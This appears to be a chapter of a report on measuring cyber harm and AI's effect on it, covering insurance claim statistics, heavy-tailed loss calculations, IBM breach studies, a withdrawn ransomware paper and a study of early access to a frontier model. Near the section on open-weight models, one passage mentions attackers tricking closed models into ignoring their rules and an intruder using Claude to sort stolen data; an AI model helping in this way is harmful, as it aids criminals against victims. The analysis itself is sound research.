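In insurance, frequency is the number of claims per 100 policies and severity is the average cost of a claim. Multiplying the two gives the cost of claims per 100 policies, which is a rate of harm among insured firms.

American insurers file a yearly supplement with state regulators. It has covered claims, losses and policies in force, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the NAIC, the regulators' national association. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that insurers received 56,323 claims in 2025, 20% more than the year before. Policies rose by 33% to 5.84 million, so claims per 100 policies fell from 1.07 to 0.96.

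That fall may be unrelated to security, because most of the new policies were endorsements, which add a small amount of cyber cover to another commercial policy. The number of endorsements grew by 54%, and they now make up 63% of policies but 4% of premiums. The number of other policies grew by about 8%. If endorsements produced no claims, claim frequency on the other policies rose by 11%.

The loss ratio, which is insurers' losses as a percentage of premiums, rose from 48.7% to 53%. This is weak evidence of growing harm, because prices had been falling for two years. Even if losses stayed the same, a 5% price cut would raise a ratio of 48.7% to 51.3%. Premium totals can also be misleading. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that their apparent growth in 2025 came from one insurer, Beazley, moving business from an offshore company to the United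 States.

### What claims leave out

*Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study for financial supervisors, cites an estimate that insurance covers only 1% of the world's cyber losses. Small and medium-sized firms are the least insured businesses. Hinton reports an estimate that 10 to 20% of them buy cover.

The firms that do buy cyber insurance are not typical. Insurers often require security measures before selling or renewing a policy. If they all began to require a second login step, for example, criminals might break into fewer insured firms and more uninsured ones. Claims would then fall even if total harm stayed the same. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reports that losses among insured German firms rose by about 70% over four years, while the economic impact of cybercrime in Germany rose by 250%. Allianz sells this insurance and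 has an interest in the comparison, and the two figures may not measure losses in the same way. If they are comparable, an index of national harm based on insured losses would have ended the period at about half the true level.

Policy terms remove more of the picture:

- A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer bears. A firm with a $25,000 deductible has little reason to report a $15,000 loss, so raising deductibles lowers the number of claims and raises their average size.
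- Exclusions remove whole categories of harm. Many policies exclude state-sponsored attacks, and standard cyber policies often exclude or sharply limit cover for payments that staff were tricked into making.
- A limit is the most that the insurer will pay. A $100 million loss under a $5 million limit may enter the insurer's accounts as $5 million.

The broker Willis studied 5,500 claims and found that insurance adequately covered more than 95% of average data breach losses (Insurance Journal, *Doing its Job*, 2026). This finding is useful to a buyer, but policy limits matter most for losses far above the average.

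Claims data also contain losses that no attacker caused. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* describes a website operator that faced thousands of legal demands over software that tracked its visitors and settled them for about $6.5 million. Chubb attributes the much lower claim rates of larger European firms mainly to the absence of such litigation. At Allianz, outages and disputes over the wrongful collection of data made up 28% of the value of large claims in 2024. An analyst measuring attacks has to exclude these claims first.

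### Cheaper claims for small firms, dearer ones for large firms

Chubb publishes frequency and severity for American firms of three sizes. The cost per policy below is the product of the two.

| Annual revenue | Claims per 100 policies, 2024 | 2025 | Average claim, 2024 | 2025 | Change in cost per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100m | 1.2 | 1.4 | $215,000 | $142,000 | −24% |
| $100m to $1bn | 6.0 | 5.2 | $619,000 | $759,000 | +6% |
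| Over $1bn | 15.2 | 10.0 | $2.2m | $4.4m | +31% |

Chubb's cost per policy for large firms rose by almost a third even though claims became less frequent, so frequency alone is not enough to show that these firms became safer. Chubb attributes the increase to business interruption and the rising cost of litigation. The fall in frequency may not be an improvement either, because the rate for large firms was around 9 in both 2022 and 2023, which makes 2024 look like the exception.

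The results for small firms are evidence against Murphy and Stone's prediction that AI would hurt poorly defended organisations most, but they don't refute it. A small firm that has met an insurer's security requirements is probably not one of the trailing-edge organisations they had in mind, and the results are from 2025, before the surge in disclosed flaws.

Another insurer, Coalition, saw a similar pattern. Its average claim fell by 19% to $116,000 in 2025, while frequency rose by 3%, so its cost per policy fell by about 17%. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) gives the frequency as 1.54% among more than 100,000 policyholders. That implies roughly 1,500 claims a year, which can change by up to 7% between years by chance. The 3% rise could therefore be chance, though a 10% rise would have been detectable.

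Allianz reported that claim severity fell by more than half in the first half of 2025 and that claims above €1 million became about 30% rarer. Allianz credits this to large companies' investment in detection and response. These trends are based on only about 300 claims, according to Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain*.

The largest of these collections is NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), with 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024. Insurers submit the claims, so a rise in their number may only mean that more insurers took part. The averages in this table cover claims that included spending on crisis services, such as investigators and lawyers:

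| | Firms under $2bn revenue | Firms of $2bn or more |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims | 98% | 2% |
| Average cost of an incident, 2020 to 2024 | $325,000 | $11.9m |
| Average cost of an incident, 2024 | $230,000 | $4.9m |
| Share of claims of $5m or more | 0.7% | 24% |

Smaller firms made 4,712 such claims and large firms made 115. At the five-year average cost per claim, the smaller firms' claims cost about $1.5 billion in total and the large firms' about $1.4 billion, nearly half the combined cost. The large firms' average fell from $11.9 million to $4.9 million, but a single claim could account for that drop. Large firms made only about 23 claims a year, so one loss of $160 million would raise a year's average by $7 million. Some claims from 2024 may also grow as lawsuits proceed.

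The main insurance evidence for the months since the flaw surge comes from the broker Marsh. Its clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). The difference is too large to be chance if the incidents were independent, and it is consistent with the record number of victims on extortion sites that summer. But Marsh doesn't say how many clients it has, one attack on a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports, and two two-week periods are weak evidence of a trend. The reports also don't show what the incidents cost.

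### How many losses it takes to see a change

The NetDiligence averages are a small example of why total losses are so hard to track. The IRIS figures for 2015 to 2024, a median loss of $603,000 and a mean of $14 million, are enough to calculate the size of the problem.

Assume that losses are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The width of that curve, σ, then follows from the ratio of mean to median:

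σ² = 2 × ln(14,000,000 / 603,000) ≈ 6.29

This curve puts the 95th percentile at $37 million, and the Cyentia Institute found it to be $32 million, so the assumption is reasonable at least up to that point. On the same curve, the most expensive 1% of incidents account for 57% of all losses, and the cheaper half account for 0.6%.

The next step is the standard deviation, which measures how widely single losses scatter around the mean. For a lognormal curve, its ratio to the mean is

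√(e^σ² − 1) = √538 ≈ 23

So the standard deviation is 23 times the mean, or about $325 million. Now suppose that the mean falls by 20% from one period to the next. An analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. These choices correspond to the standard values 0.84 and 1.96. If losses are independent and equally scattered in both periods, the number of recorded losses needed in each is

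n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 538 / 0.20² ≈ 210,000

For the median, the analyst can compare the average logarithm of the losses, where a 20% fall is a shift of ln 0.8, or −0.223:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 6.29 / 0.223² ≈ 2,000

Measuring the typical loss thus takes about a hundredth as much data as measuring the mean. NetDiligence gathers roughly 2,000 claims a year, about enough to detect a 20% change in the median. IRIS has about 12,000 incidents a year, most of them without a loss figure. Even if every incident had one, it would take 17 years to collect the 210,000 losses needed to measure the mean for one period. The same problem made the Cyentia Institute's estimates of the 95th percentile unreliable in its yearly trends, so it used the 90th instead.

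The 210,000 figure is rough because the formula assumes that the averages follow a bell curve, which is doubtful with such heavy tails. An analyst could instead use about 8,000 losses by fitting a lognormal curve to each period and calculating the mean from it, but that method assumes the shape of the tail. If AI made only the rarest and largest attacks more destructive, the fitted curve would barely change.

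Policy limits make an insurer's average loss much steadier, but they hide the size of the largest losses. If insurers capped every loss on the IRIS curve at $5 million, they would record an average of $1.7 million instead of $14 million.

### Surveys that depend on one or two answers

Rare, very large losses can also distort surveys, where nobody checks the answers. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows how much a single answer can change an estimate. If a survey of 1,000 people represents 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

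In a 2006 survey of identity theft for the US Federal Trade Commission, two of almost 5,000 responses would have added $37.3 billion to estimated losses, more than tripling the total, if the researchers had not discarded them. One of the two reported a $999,999 "theft of intellectual property". The commission's estimates for 2004, 2006 and 2008 were $47 billion, $15.6 billion and $54 billion. Florêncio and Herley thought this pattern was more likely to be noise than a real fall and recovery.

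Random errors don't cancel out in surveys that ask people about their losses, because a respondent can overstate a loss without limit but can't report less than zero. The problem is worse when few people are victims. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent a loss, half the reported victims are fictitious.

Florêncio and Herley recommend ignoring any estimate that gives a mean without a median. They treat a high ratio of mean to median as a warning sign. For American household wealth the ratio is about 4, and researchers who study it draw an additional sample of very rich households to measure the top of the distribution accurately. Florêncio and Herley think an ordinary survey would have to be infeasibly large when the ratio is higher than that, and in IRIS it is 23.

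Insurers ask for evidence, which keeps the invented $50,000 loss out of their data. But checking losses doesn't make large ones more frequent, so the sample still contains too few of them.

### When one attack outweighs the trend

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion. In 2024 the ransomware attack on Change Healthcare cost its owner, UnitedHealth, about $3 billion by the company's account, which is more than eight times the worldwide drop in ransom payments that year.

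The attack on Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025 affected more than 5,000 British organisations and halted production for five weeks. It cost an estimated $2.5 billion (£1.9 billion), more than the 4,712 claims from smaller firms in the NetDiligence table combined. The British survey of businesses that autumn found no rise in the attack rate. Both results can be right, because one very large loss can raise the total even when attacks don't become more common. If a country's ordinary losses fell from £10 billion to £9 billion in a year with one such attack, its total would still rise to £10.9 billion.

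Counting the very large attacks does not solve the problem. Suppose a country suffers one billion-dollar attack every four years on average. It would average 2.5 per decade, but 29% of decades would have one or none even if the risk stayed the same. If better defence halved the risk, that share would rise to 64%. A decade with so few attacks would therefore be only weak evidence of improvement, and a year without one would be almost no evidence. This limits what can be concluded from Healey and Jain's 2025 finding that insurance payouts for catastrophic cyber incidents were the only measure of consequences that was clearly falling.

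### Substitutes for waiting for a catastrophe

Since catastrophes are too rare to give a timely trend, analysts can look for more frequent events or conditions that are related to them.

Shared dependencies are the most direct candidate. Insurers worry less about ordinary ransomware than about a single failure that hits many customers at once, which they call accumulation risk. Currat and colleagues report that three companies provide over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure and that each had a significant outage in 2025. Regulators could track how many firms would have to stop work if a given supplier failed for a day. This would measure the possible size of a disaster but not its likelihood, so the measure would stay the same even if AI made the big providers much harder to break into.

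Insurance claims are a partial check on how much disruption actually occurs. At Allianz, losses from failures at a supplier rose from 6% of the value of large claims in 2024 to 15% in the first half of 2025. Because there are so few large claims, one or two incidents could account for the increase.

Near misses are more common than disasters. One example is the flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a widely used cryptography library. As with flaw counts, a rising number of near misses may only reflect better searching. A more informative measure would be the share of serious flaws that defenders found before attackers did, in a fixed list of widely used components. A rising share would suggest that defenders were closing off routes to a catastrophe, although attacks that remain secret would make the share look too high.

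Credit ratings rely on the judgement of analysts who already assess companies' finances. Moody's gave Healey and Jain figures showing a growing number of downgrades and other negative credit events caused by cyber incidents. A rating agency knows how many companies it covers, so it can calculate how common these events are among them. But it covers few small firms, and part of the growth may come from analysts paying more attention to cyber risk.

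Emergency declarations capture public disruption that a company's accounts miss, such as a fuel shortage. Healey and Jain counted declarations by countries and American states, and found none caused by cyber incidents before 2015 and a growing number since. Most were responses to one event, the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline, so analysts should count incidents rather than declarations. Even that count depends on what politicians consider serious enough to declare an emergency.

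Crisis meetings have a similar weakness as a measure. The Change Healthcare attack required daily meetings of senior US security officials for more than a week. Few if any incidents reached that level between 2003 and 2005, when Healey worked at the White House, but officials may now call such meetings more readily. Healey and Jain suggest that the US government publish how often it declares a "significant cyber incident", which would at least give outsiders a regular series to examine.

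Investors also put a price on the risk of extreme losses. In 2025 insurers sold more than $1.3 billion of cyber catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if a large enough event occurs. A rise in the interest buyers demand could signal growing danger before any disaster, but it could also mean that investors had found better uses for their money. Insurers and investors also rely on models of events that have seldom happened. Currat and colleagues note that only a few vendors supply the catastrophe models insurers use, so an error in one could affect many prices.

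## Breaches labelled as AI attacks, and better ways to isolate AI's effect

Insurance claims show what an attack cost, but seldom whether the attacker used AI. IBM, which sells security products, asks breached organisations about this. Its *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the average cost of an AI-enabled breach at $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. These averages cover different breaches at different firms, so the difference could have causes other than AI. To isolate AI's effect, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it.

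### How IBM counts AI attacks

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the study for IBM. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that the study included more than 3,500 interviews.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* bases its estimates on interviews with people who know the breach, such as security staff and finance managers, who are asked to place each type of cost on a number line. The costs cover detection, notification, response and lost business. The average excludes very small and very large breaches. No breach in the 2025 edition exposed more than 113,620 records, so the study misses most of the rare, extremely costly breaches that dominate total losses.

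Neither IBM's announcement nor its online summary defines "AI-enabled". The label presumably depends on what the interviewees noticed or what investigators told them. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that 45% of the AI attacks involved deepfake impersonation, 19% AI-enabled malware and 19% AI-generated phishing. A company can discover a deepfake when the real manager denies having called, but it has no similar way to tell whether AI wrote a phishing email or helped the attacker find a flaw. The count therefore probably over-represents the uses of AI that victims can detect.

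The reported 56% rise in AI attacks is also doubtful. It matches an increase from 16% to 25%, but IBM described the 16% as a share of all breaches and the 25% as a share of malicious ones. Malicious attacks caused 51% of breaches in the 2025 edition and 55% in the 2026 edition, so the choice of base matters:

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Breached organisations | 600 | 602 |
| Malicious breaches (implied) | 306 | 331 |
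| AI-enabled breaches, if both shares refer to malicious breaches | 49 | 83 |
| AI-enabled breaches, if the 16% refers to all breaches | 96 | 83 |

If IBM merely worded the earlier figure loosely, AI attacks rose steeply. If it changed the base, they became slightly less common.

### Why the extra $1 million is not AI's effect

The size of the gap depends on what the AI-enabled breaches are compared with. The $4.99 million average includes them. If there were 83, the other 519 breaches cost $4.83 million on average, and the gap between the two groups is nearly $1.2 million. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) describes the $1 million as the difference from traditional malicious attacks, which would be a third comparison.

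A year earlier, in the 2025 edition, breaches in which attackers used AI cost $4.49 million on average, only $50,000 more than the overall average. The gap may have grown because AI attacks became much more damaging, or because Ponemon recruits different organisations each time. IBM warns in the 2025 edition that margins of error can't be applied to its results because the sample isn't scientific.

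Attackers may also have used AI against victims whose breaches would have been expensive anyway. The average American breach cost $11.5 million. American organisations made up 11% of the 2025 sample. If the 2026 sample was similar, breaches elsewhere cost about $4.2 million on average. A group of breaches in which a quarter of the victims were American would then average $6 million, even if AI added nothing to their cost. IBM also found AI attacks concentrated in finance and energy, and the average financial breach cost $6.3 million.

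Even a perfect match on country and industry wouldn't show whether the attacks would have happened without AI, which is the main question. The 83 breaches cost about $500 million in total. AI's effect on these firms could range from zero, if the same criminals would have broken in anyway and done the same damage, to the full $500 million, if none of the attacks would have happened. Multiplying the 83 breaches by the $1 million gap gives $83 million, but the data don't support that estimate over any other in this range.

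### Why the $1.93 million is not a saving

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) also compares organisations that use AI and automation extensively in security with organisations that use none. Breaches at the first group cost $1.93 million less. IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) attributes this difference to the tools.

Firms that buy advanced security tools tend to have larger security budgets and more skilled staff, either of which could make a breach cheaper. In the 2025 edition, organisations with a severe shortage of security skills paid $5.22 million per breach, while the rest paid $3.65 million. That gap is almost as large as the one for AI, and many of the same firms may account for both gaps.

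The 2025 edition lists 21 factors that lowered the cost of a breach, with an amount for each. These amounts total about $3.8 million, more than three-quarters of the cost of an average breach, so they are unlikely to be separate savings. One factor, worth $197,000, is "quantum security tools", which protect data against future quantum computers. No criminal had such a computer, so the tools can hardly have reduced the damage from these breaches. The firms that bought them were probably better prepared in other ways, and the same could be true of firms that bought AI.

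Better detection can also produce a gap in average cost per breach without preventing any damage. For example, two firms might each suffer two $6 million breaches and two $2 million breaches. The firm with AI monitoring finds all four, for an average of $4 million, while the other notices only the two large ones, for an average of $6 million. The AI user appears to save $2 million per breach, although both firms lost the same amount.

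The study also can't show how many attacks AI prevented, because it includes only firms that had a breach. If AI stopped nine attacks out of ten, those nine would be missing from the data. A vendor could get a much better estimate by giving a new tool to a random half of the customers on its waiting list and comparing the two halves' losses, including firms that had no breach.

### The ransomware paper that MIT withdrew

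The label "AI attack" can also be wrong for most of the attacks it covers. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, to criminals who used AI. It was a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security. Its summary made the stronger claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024.

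The 2,272 attacks are all those listed for eight gangs. Siegel and colleagues classed each gang as a user of AI and then counted all its attacks, without requiring evidence that any particular attack used AI. For Akira, which had 314 attacks, they cited a web page warning that the gang was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025. Nearly all the attacks in the count happened before then. Reclassifying LockBit, which had 815 attacks, as a gang that doesn't use AI would reduce the share from 81% to 52%.

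The paper also called the 2017 NotPetya malware an example of an AI-powered attack. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, dismissed the findings as "almost complete nonsense". MIT Sloan took the paper down and said it was being updated. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that people should find a way to measure it.

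That second point is reasonable. But even a correct count of attacks that used AI would only measure how common AI is among criminals, just as a count of burglars with cars measures how many of them drive. To estimate how many attacks AI causes, one would have to know how many the same criminals would carry out without it.

### Comparing software with and without early access

Difference-in-differences is a method for estimating what would have happened without a change. It compares the change over time in a group that received something with the change in a similar group that did not. Take some software whose maintainers got early access to a strong AI model, and similar software whose maintainers did not. The numbers are invented:

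| Break-ins per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Software with early access | 200 | 220 |
| Similar software without it | 100 | 150 |

Break-ins through the first group, which had early access, rose by 10%, from 200 to 220. Break-ins through the second group, which didn't, rose by 50%. If break-ins through the first group would also have risen by 50% without early access, there would have been 300, so early access prevented 80. A before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would show only the 10% rise, which would suggest that early access failed.

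The estimate depends on whether break-ins in both groups would have grown by the same percentage or by the same number. If they would have grown by the same number, the first group would have had 250, and early access prevented only 30. Analysts usually check which assumption fits several earlier periods, but they can't observe whether it would have continued to hold.

AI companies favour the makers of important software when choosing partners, and attackers also care most about that software. If AI led criminals to concentrate on the most widely used programs, attacks on partners' software would have grown faster than attacks on other software even without early access, and the method would underestimate the benefit of that access.

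Attackers who move elsewhere cause the opposite error. Suppose that, without early access, break-ins would have risen to 260 in the first group and 130 in the second. Early access prevents 40 break-ins in the first group, but attackers carry out 20 more in the second instead. This gives the 220 and 150 in the table above. Total break-ins are 370 instead of 390, a reduction of 20, but the method estimates a reduction of 80. An analyst measuring aggregate harm therefore has to count break-ins across everyone, including the unprotected group.

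### What the first such study found

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, has applied the method to Project Glasswing. The study compares 13 large firms that had access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models, from October 2025 to September 2026. The main outcome is N, the number of flaws in a firm's products that become public in a month:

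log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

The firm effect absorbs lasting differences, such as Microsoft having far more software than a maker of routers. The month effect absorbs whatever happened to all firms at once. The remaining difference, β, came to 0.784, which corresponds to a rise of about 120%. Other versions of the comparison gave different sizes:

| Comparison | Estimated change in disclosed flaws |
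|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | +119% |
| Same data, with a model of the count itself | +211% |
| Only the 27 best-identified Chinese technology firms | about +90% |
| 26 large firms outside China, up to May 2026 | +40% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretend launch a year earlier | −3% |

The last row is reassuring, because the method should show no effect when nothing happened. The 40% estimate is far below the main one, but much of the difference may come from the shorter period, since the gap between the Glasswing firms and the Chinese firms was also smaller in April and May than later. Mosk had to stop in May because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June.

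The Chinese firms could use domestic AI, so the study doesn't compare firms that had AI with firms that had none. On one test of building working attacks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview 57.2. Chinese firms also lacked access to other American models, including two that Anthropic released publicly in April and May. The result held when Mosk adjusted for American models available since February, but the estimate could still include some benefit from models released later.

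A rise in disclosures doesn't show that harm fell, so the results on attackers matter more. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms, while the number of exploited flaws didn't change. Most of the fall in the share therefore comes from the rise in disclosures. If disclosures rise by 120% and the number of exploited flaws stays level, the share drops by 54% without anyone being safer.

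The number of flaws attackers used stayed level, which still suggests that publishing so many more flaws didn't give attackers many more to use, as critics of Glasswing had feared. But the count is small. Before the launch, attackers used roughly six of these firms' flaws a month within two months of disclosure, so chance alone could move a half-year count by about a third in either direction.

Mosk also found a shift to other targets, but among bug hunters rather than criminals. Once Glasswing began, outside researchers who had worked only on the member firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, while their reports on other companies' software rose to roughly 2.5 times the earlier level. These researchers had no access to Mythos Preview and now had to compete with firms that did. If criminals respond in the same way, some of the harm Glasswing prevents will reappear at other firms.

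The study found no sign that the extra work slowed repair. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys such reports and passes them to vendors, the results rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. This contrasts with the backlog in Anthropic's ledger, but the vendors studied are among the world's richest software companies, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers. The measure covers only flaws that vendors fixed and disclosed. Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the fixes, so the effect on break-ins and losses remains unknown.

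### Before and after a model's release

Event studies look for a change at a known date. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, used the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They examined 464 million reported malicious internet addresses and 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams over about two years, with this model:

reports = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after release + β₃ × time since release + error

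The first two terms extend the old trend. β₂ measures a jump at the release, and β₃ measures the change in slope afterwards. Luu and Samuel present the results as evidence of an association between generative AI and cybercrime.

A change in harm after an AI release is weak evidence that the release caused it if other events happened around the same time. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the same month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The collapse may have changed both what scammers did and how many people reported losses. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began nine months earlier and could have distorted the trend before the release. Similarly, the police operation against the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024 could hide a harmful effect of any model released that month, or make a useless defensive tool look effective.

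The shape of a change in harm can help show whether AI caused it. Criminals need time to learn a tool, so AI should mostly change the slope of the trend. A jump within days of a release is more likely to come from something else, such as new publicity about scams. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, supports gradual adoption. It found that discussion of topics such as chatbot quality and automated article writing changed after ChatGPT's release, around the time several later models came out. Such posts show interest in AI, but not whether anyone used it to do harm.

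Luu and Samuel point out that adding a control series would strengthen this kind of study. Researchers could also use many releases instead of one, because a single war or police operation can coincide with one release but is unlikely to coincide with ten.

### When open-weight models catch up

Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview to the public, so for attackers, a better date than its announcement is when similar abilities reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Epoch AI estimated how far these models lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, which Mosk cites, similarly found that the best Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models from four to seven months earlier.

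Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between early October and early November 2026. If the delay before open-weight models catch up protects defenders, attacks should rise after that, especially against software that nobody had searched for flaws with a strong model in the meantime. Extortion sites listed a record number of victims from July to September, which is too early for open-weight models of that strength to be the cause, although weaker models may have contributed.

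A study of catch-up dates is possible, but no one has done one yet. It would need to cover several generations of models, since a single date would have the same weakness as the release of ChatGPT. Attackers can also use closed models before the catch-up, for instance by tricking them into ignoring their rules. The intruder who used Claude to sort stolen data in 2025 didn't have to wait for an open-weight version. Such access would make the periods before and after the catch-up less distinct.

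The catch-up date also depends on how researchers measure ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares models whose developers keep increasing their spending on computing with models trained on a fixed budget. It proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, if more computing never lowers the score. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap may last forever.

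On a test of 100 known flaws, a leading model might exploit 80 this year and 99 in two years, while a cheaper one goes from 50 to 97, so the gap shrinks from 30 flaws to two. But if the longest attack each can complete alone grows from 30 steps to 120 for the leader and from 15 to 60 for the cheaper model, that gap widens from 15 steps to 60. The cheaper model is still just as far behind in time, since it always needs one more doubling to reach the leader's current level. The first measure probably matters more for a criminal who attacks small firms through old flaws, and the second for a spy agency trying to cross a well-defended network.

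### Outcomes that AI should not change

Researchers can check any of these comparisons by applying the same method to an outcome that AI should not affect. If the method finds an effect there too, something other than AI is influencing the results. The $197,000 figure for quantum security tools is an accidental example of this check. Mosk's pretend launch is a similar check that uses a date instead of an outcome.

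Lost paper files would be a suitable check for breach records. If reported hacking rises by 20% after a model's release while reports of lost paper files rise by 12%, a new disclosure law or greater public attention probably explains the 12% rise and may explain a similar part of the 20% rise. Dividing 1.20 by 1.12 leaves a rise of about 7%, which could reflect AI and anything else that affects hacking.

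IBM could run a check of this kind with data it already has. Human error and IT failure caused 45% of the breaches in its 2026 report. If these breaches also cost much less at firms with AI defences, good general management would be a likely reason. The test would be imperfect, because AI monitoring can also help firms discover accidents sooner.

Outcomes that AI doesn't affect are becoming harder to find. Accidental leaks used to be a reasonable choice, but employees now paste company data into chatbots. Baker Donelson reports that the share of incidents involving unapproved use of AI by staff rose from 20% to 43% in IBM's latest report. Counts of lost paper files avoid that problem, but they don't reflect events that affect only hackers. For example, a police raid on a ransomware gang would change the number of attacks but not the number of lost files.

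### Expert estimates and contests between AI agents

Real-world comparisons take months or years, so some researchers estimate risk from what AI models can do in tests. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes nine attack scenarios. For each, it breaks the attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts made estimates over several rounds, language models simulated further experts, and both linked their estimates to AI models' scores on hacking tests. A simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainty. The results suggested that AI makes attacks more effective, faster and wider-reaching, for reasons that differed between scenarios.

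Because the estimates are multiplied together, small changes in them can greatly change the result. If AI raises the first three factors by 20% each and damage by 10%, expected harm rises by 90%. If the experts had said 10% for all four, it would rise by 46%. Both figures are based on expert judgment rather than observed attacks. The scenarios also cover only AI's help to attackers, so calculating its net effect would require a similar estimate for defenders. They are still useful for deciding what to measure. For example, if a scenario depends on many more people becoming capable of an attack, researchers can look for new gangs.

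*Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025) tested AI agents in 23 contests in which each side had to protect its own vulnerable machine while trying to break into its opponent's. Defending agents patched a flaw in 54.3% of attempts, while attacking agents gained entry in 28.3%. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when they also had to keep the machine working, as a business would need, and to 15.2% when they had to prevent every intrusion as well.

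Under these stricter conditions, the attackers' rate was 28.3% and the defenders' was 15.2%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with 46 attempts on each side, which would be too few to detect a difference of this size reliably, so the result doesn't show that the sides were equal.

The contests avoid the problem of unequal groups, since both sides start with the same machines and the same kind of AI. For the same reason, they leave out much of what determines harm. The machines have no customers who postpone updates and no data worth stealing, and attackers can't switch to an easier victim. A higher defenders' score would show that AI had become better at repairing a machine under attack, but whether losses fell would depend on how many organisations used it and how attackers responded.

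## Building a set of indicators: the Columbia scorecard and a tracker for frontier AI

Experiments and comparisons can isolate AI's effect in one part of cybersecurity, but governments also need to measure regularly whether defenders are gaining overall. The best-developed attempt to do this is the Columbia University scorecard that Healey and Jain published in July 2025. They found that attackers faced more obstacles and software had become safer, but the damage from attacks had not fallen. Several of their encouraging measures got worse over the following year, and some of their indicators are harder to interpret now that AI can find and exploit flaws.

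### What should happen if defenders are gaining

Healey and Jain define winning as a lasting shift of system-wide advantage from attackers to defenders. They sort measures into threat, vulnerability and consequence. For each category, they write propositions stating what people should observe if defenders were gaining. A count alone often can't show which side is gaining. For example, Google observed 97 zero-days in 2023, over 50% more than in 2022. The increase could mean that attackers had grown stronger or that defenders had blocked easier methods of attack.

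| | What people should observe if defenders are gaining |
|---|---|
| Threat | Attackers give up easy methods, such as logging in with stolen passwords, for harder ones. Organisations find and eject intruders sooner. Zero-days cost more. Gangs earn less, and small ones merge or close. |
| Vulnerability | Flaws are less severe and harder to exploit. No single type of flaw dominates. Attackers use newer flaws because users have patched the old ones. Less abandoned code remains in use. |
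| Consequence | There are fewer incidents, and fewer that hit thousands of organisations at once. Losses and deaths fall. |

*Is Defense Winning?* (Healey, Jain and Dab, 2024), an earlier set of slides, has a longer list of propositions, including that the average number of victims per incident should fall towards one. North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures hit a single company, whereas NotPetya hit thousands. Healey and colleagues concede that many of the propositions are ambiguous alone and meaningful only in groups.

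### Safer software, but no less harm

The main evidence on threat is the time it takes to detect an intruder. Healey and Jain report that in the cases Mandiant investigates, this time fell from more than 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen. Verizon and the security firm Secureworks also found large falls, and IBM found a much smaller one. Healey and Jain say the improvement remains after adjusting for the growth of ransomware, which could produce such a fall by itself because gangs announce their presence when they demand money.

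To measure vulnerability, the Columbia scorecard relies heavily on data from Veracode, a company that scans customers' software for flaws. Veracode checks applications against the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of the most critical risks to web applications. The share of applications with none of the listed flaws rose from 23% in 2010 to 32% in 2020 and 52% in 2025. Cobalt, a company that customers hire to try to break into their systems, found that the median time to fix a serious flaw had dropped from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days.

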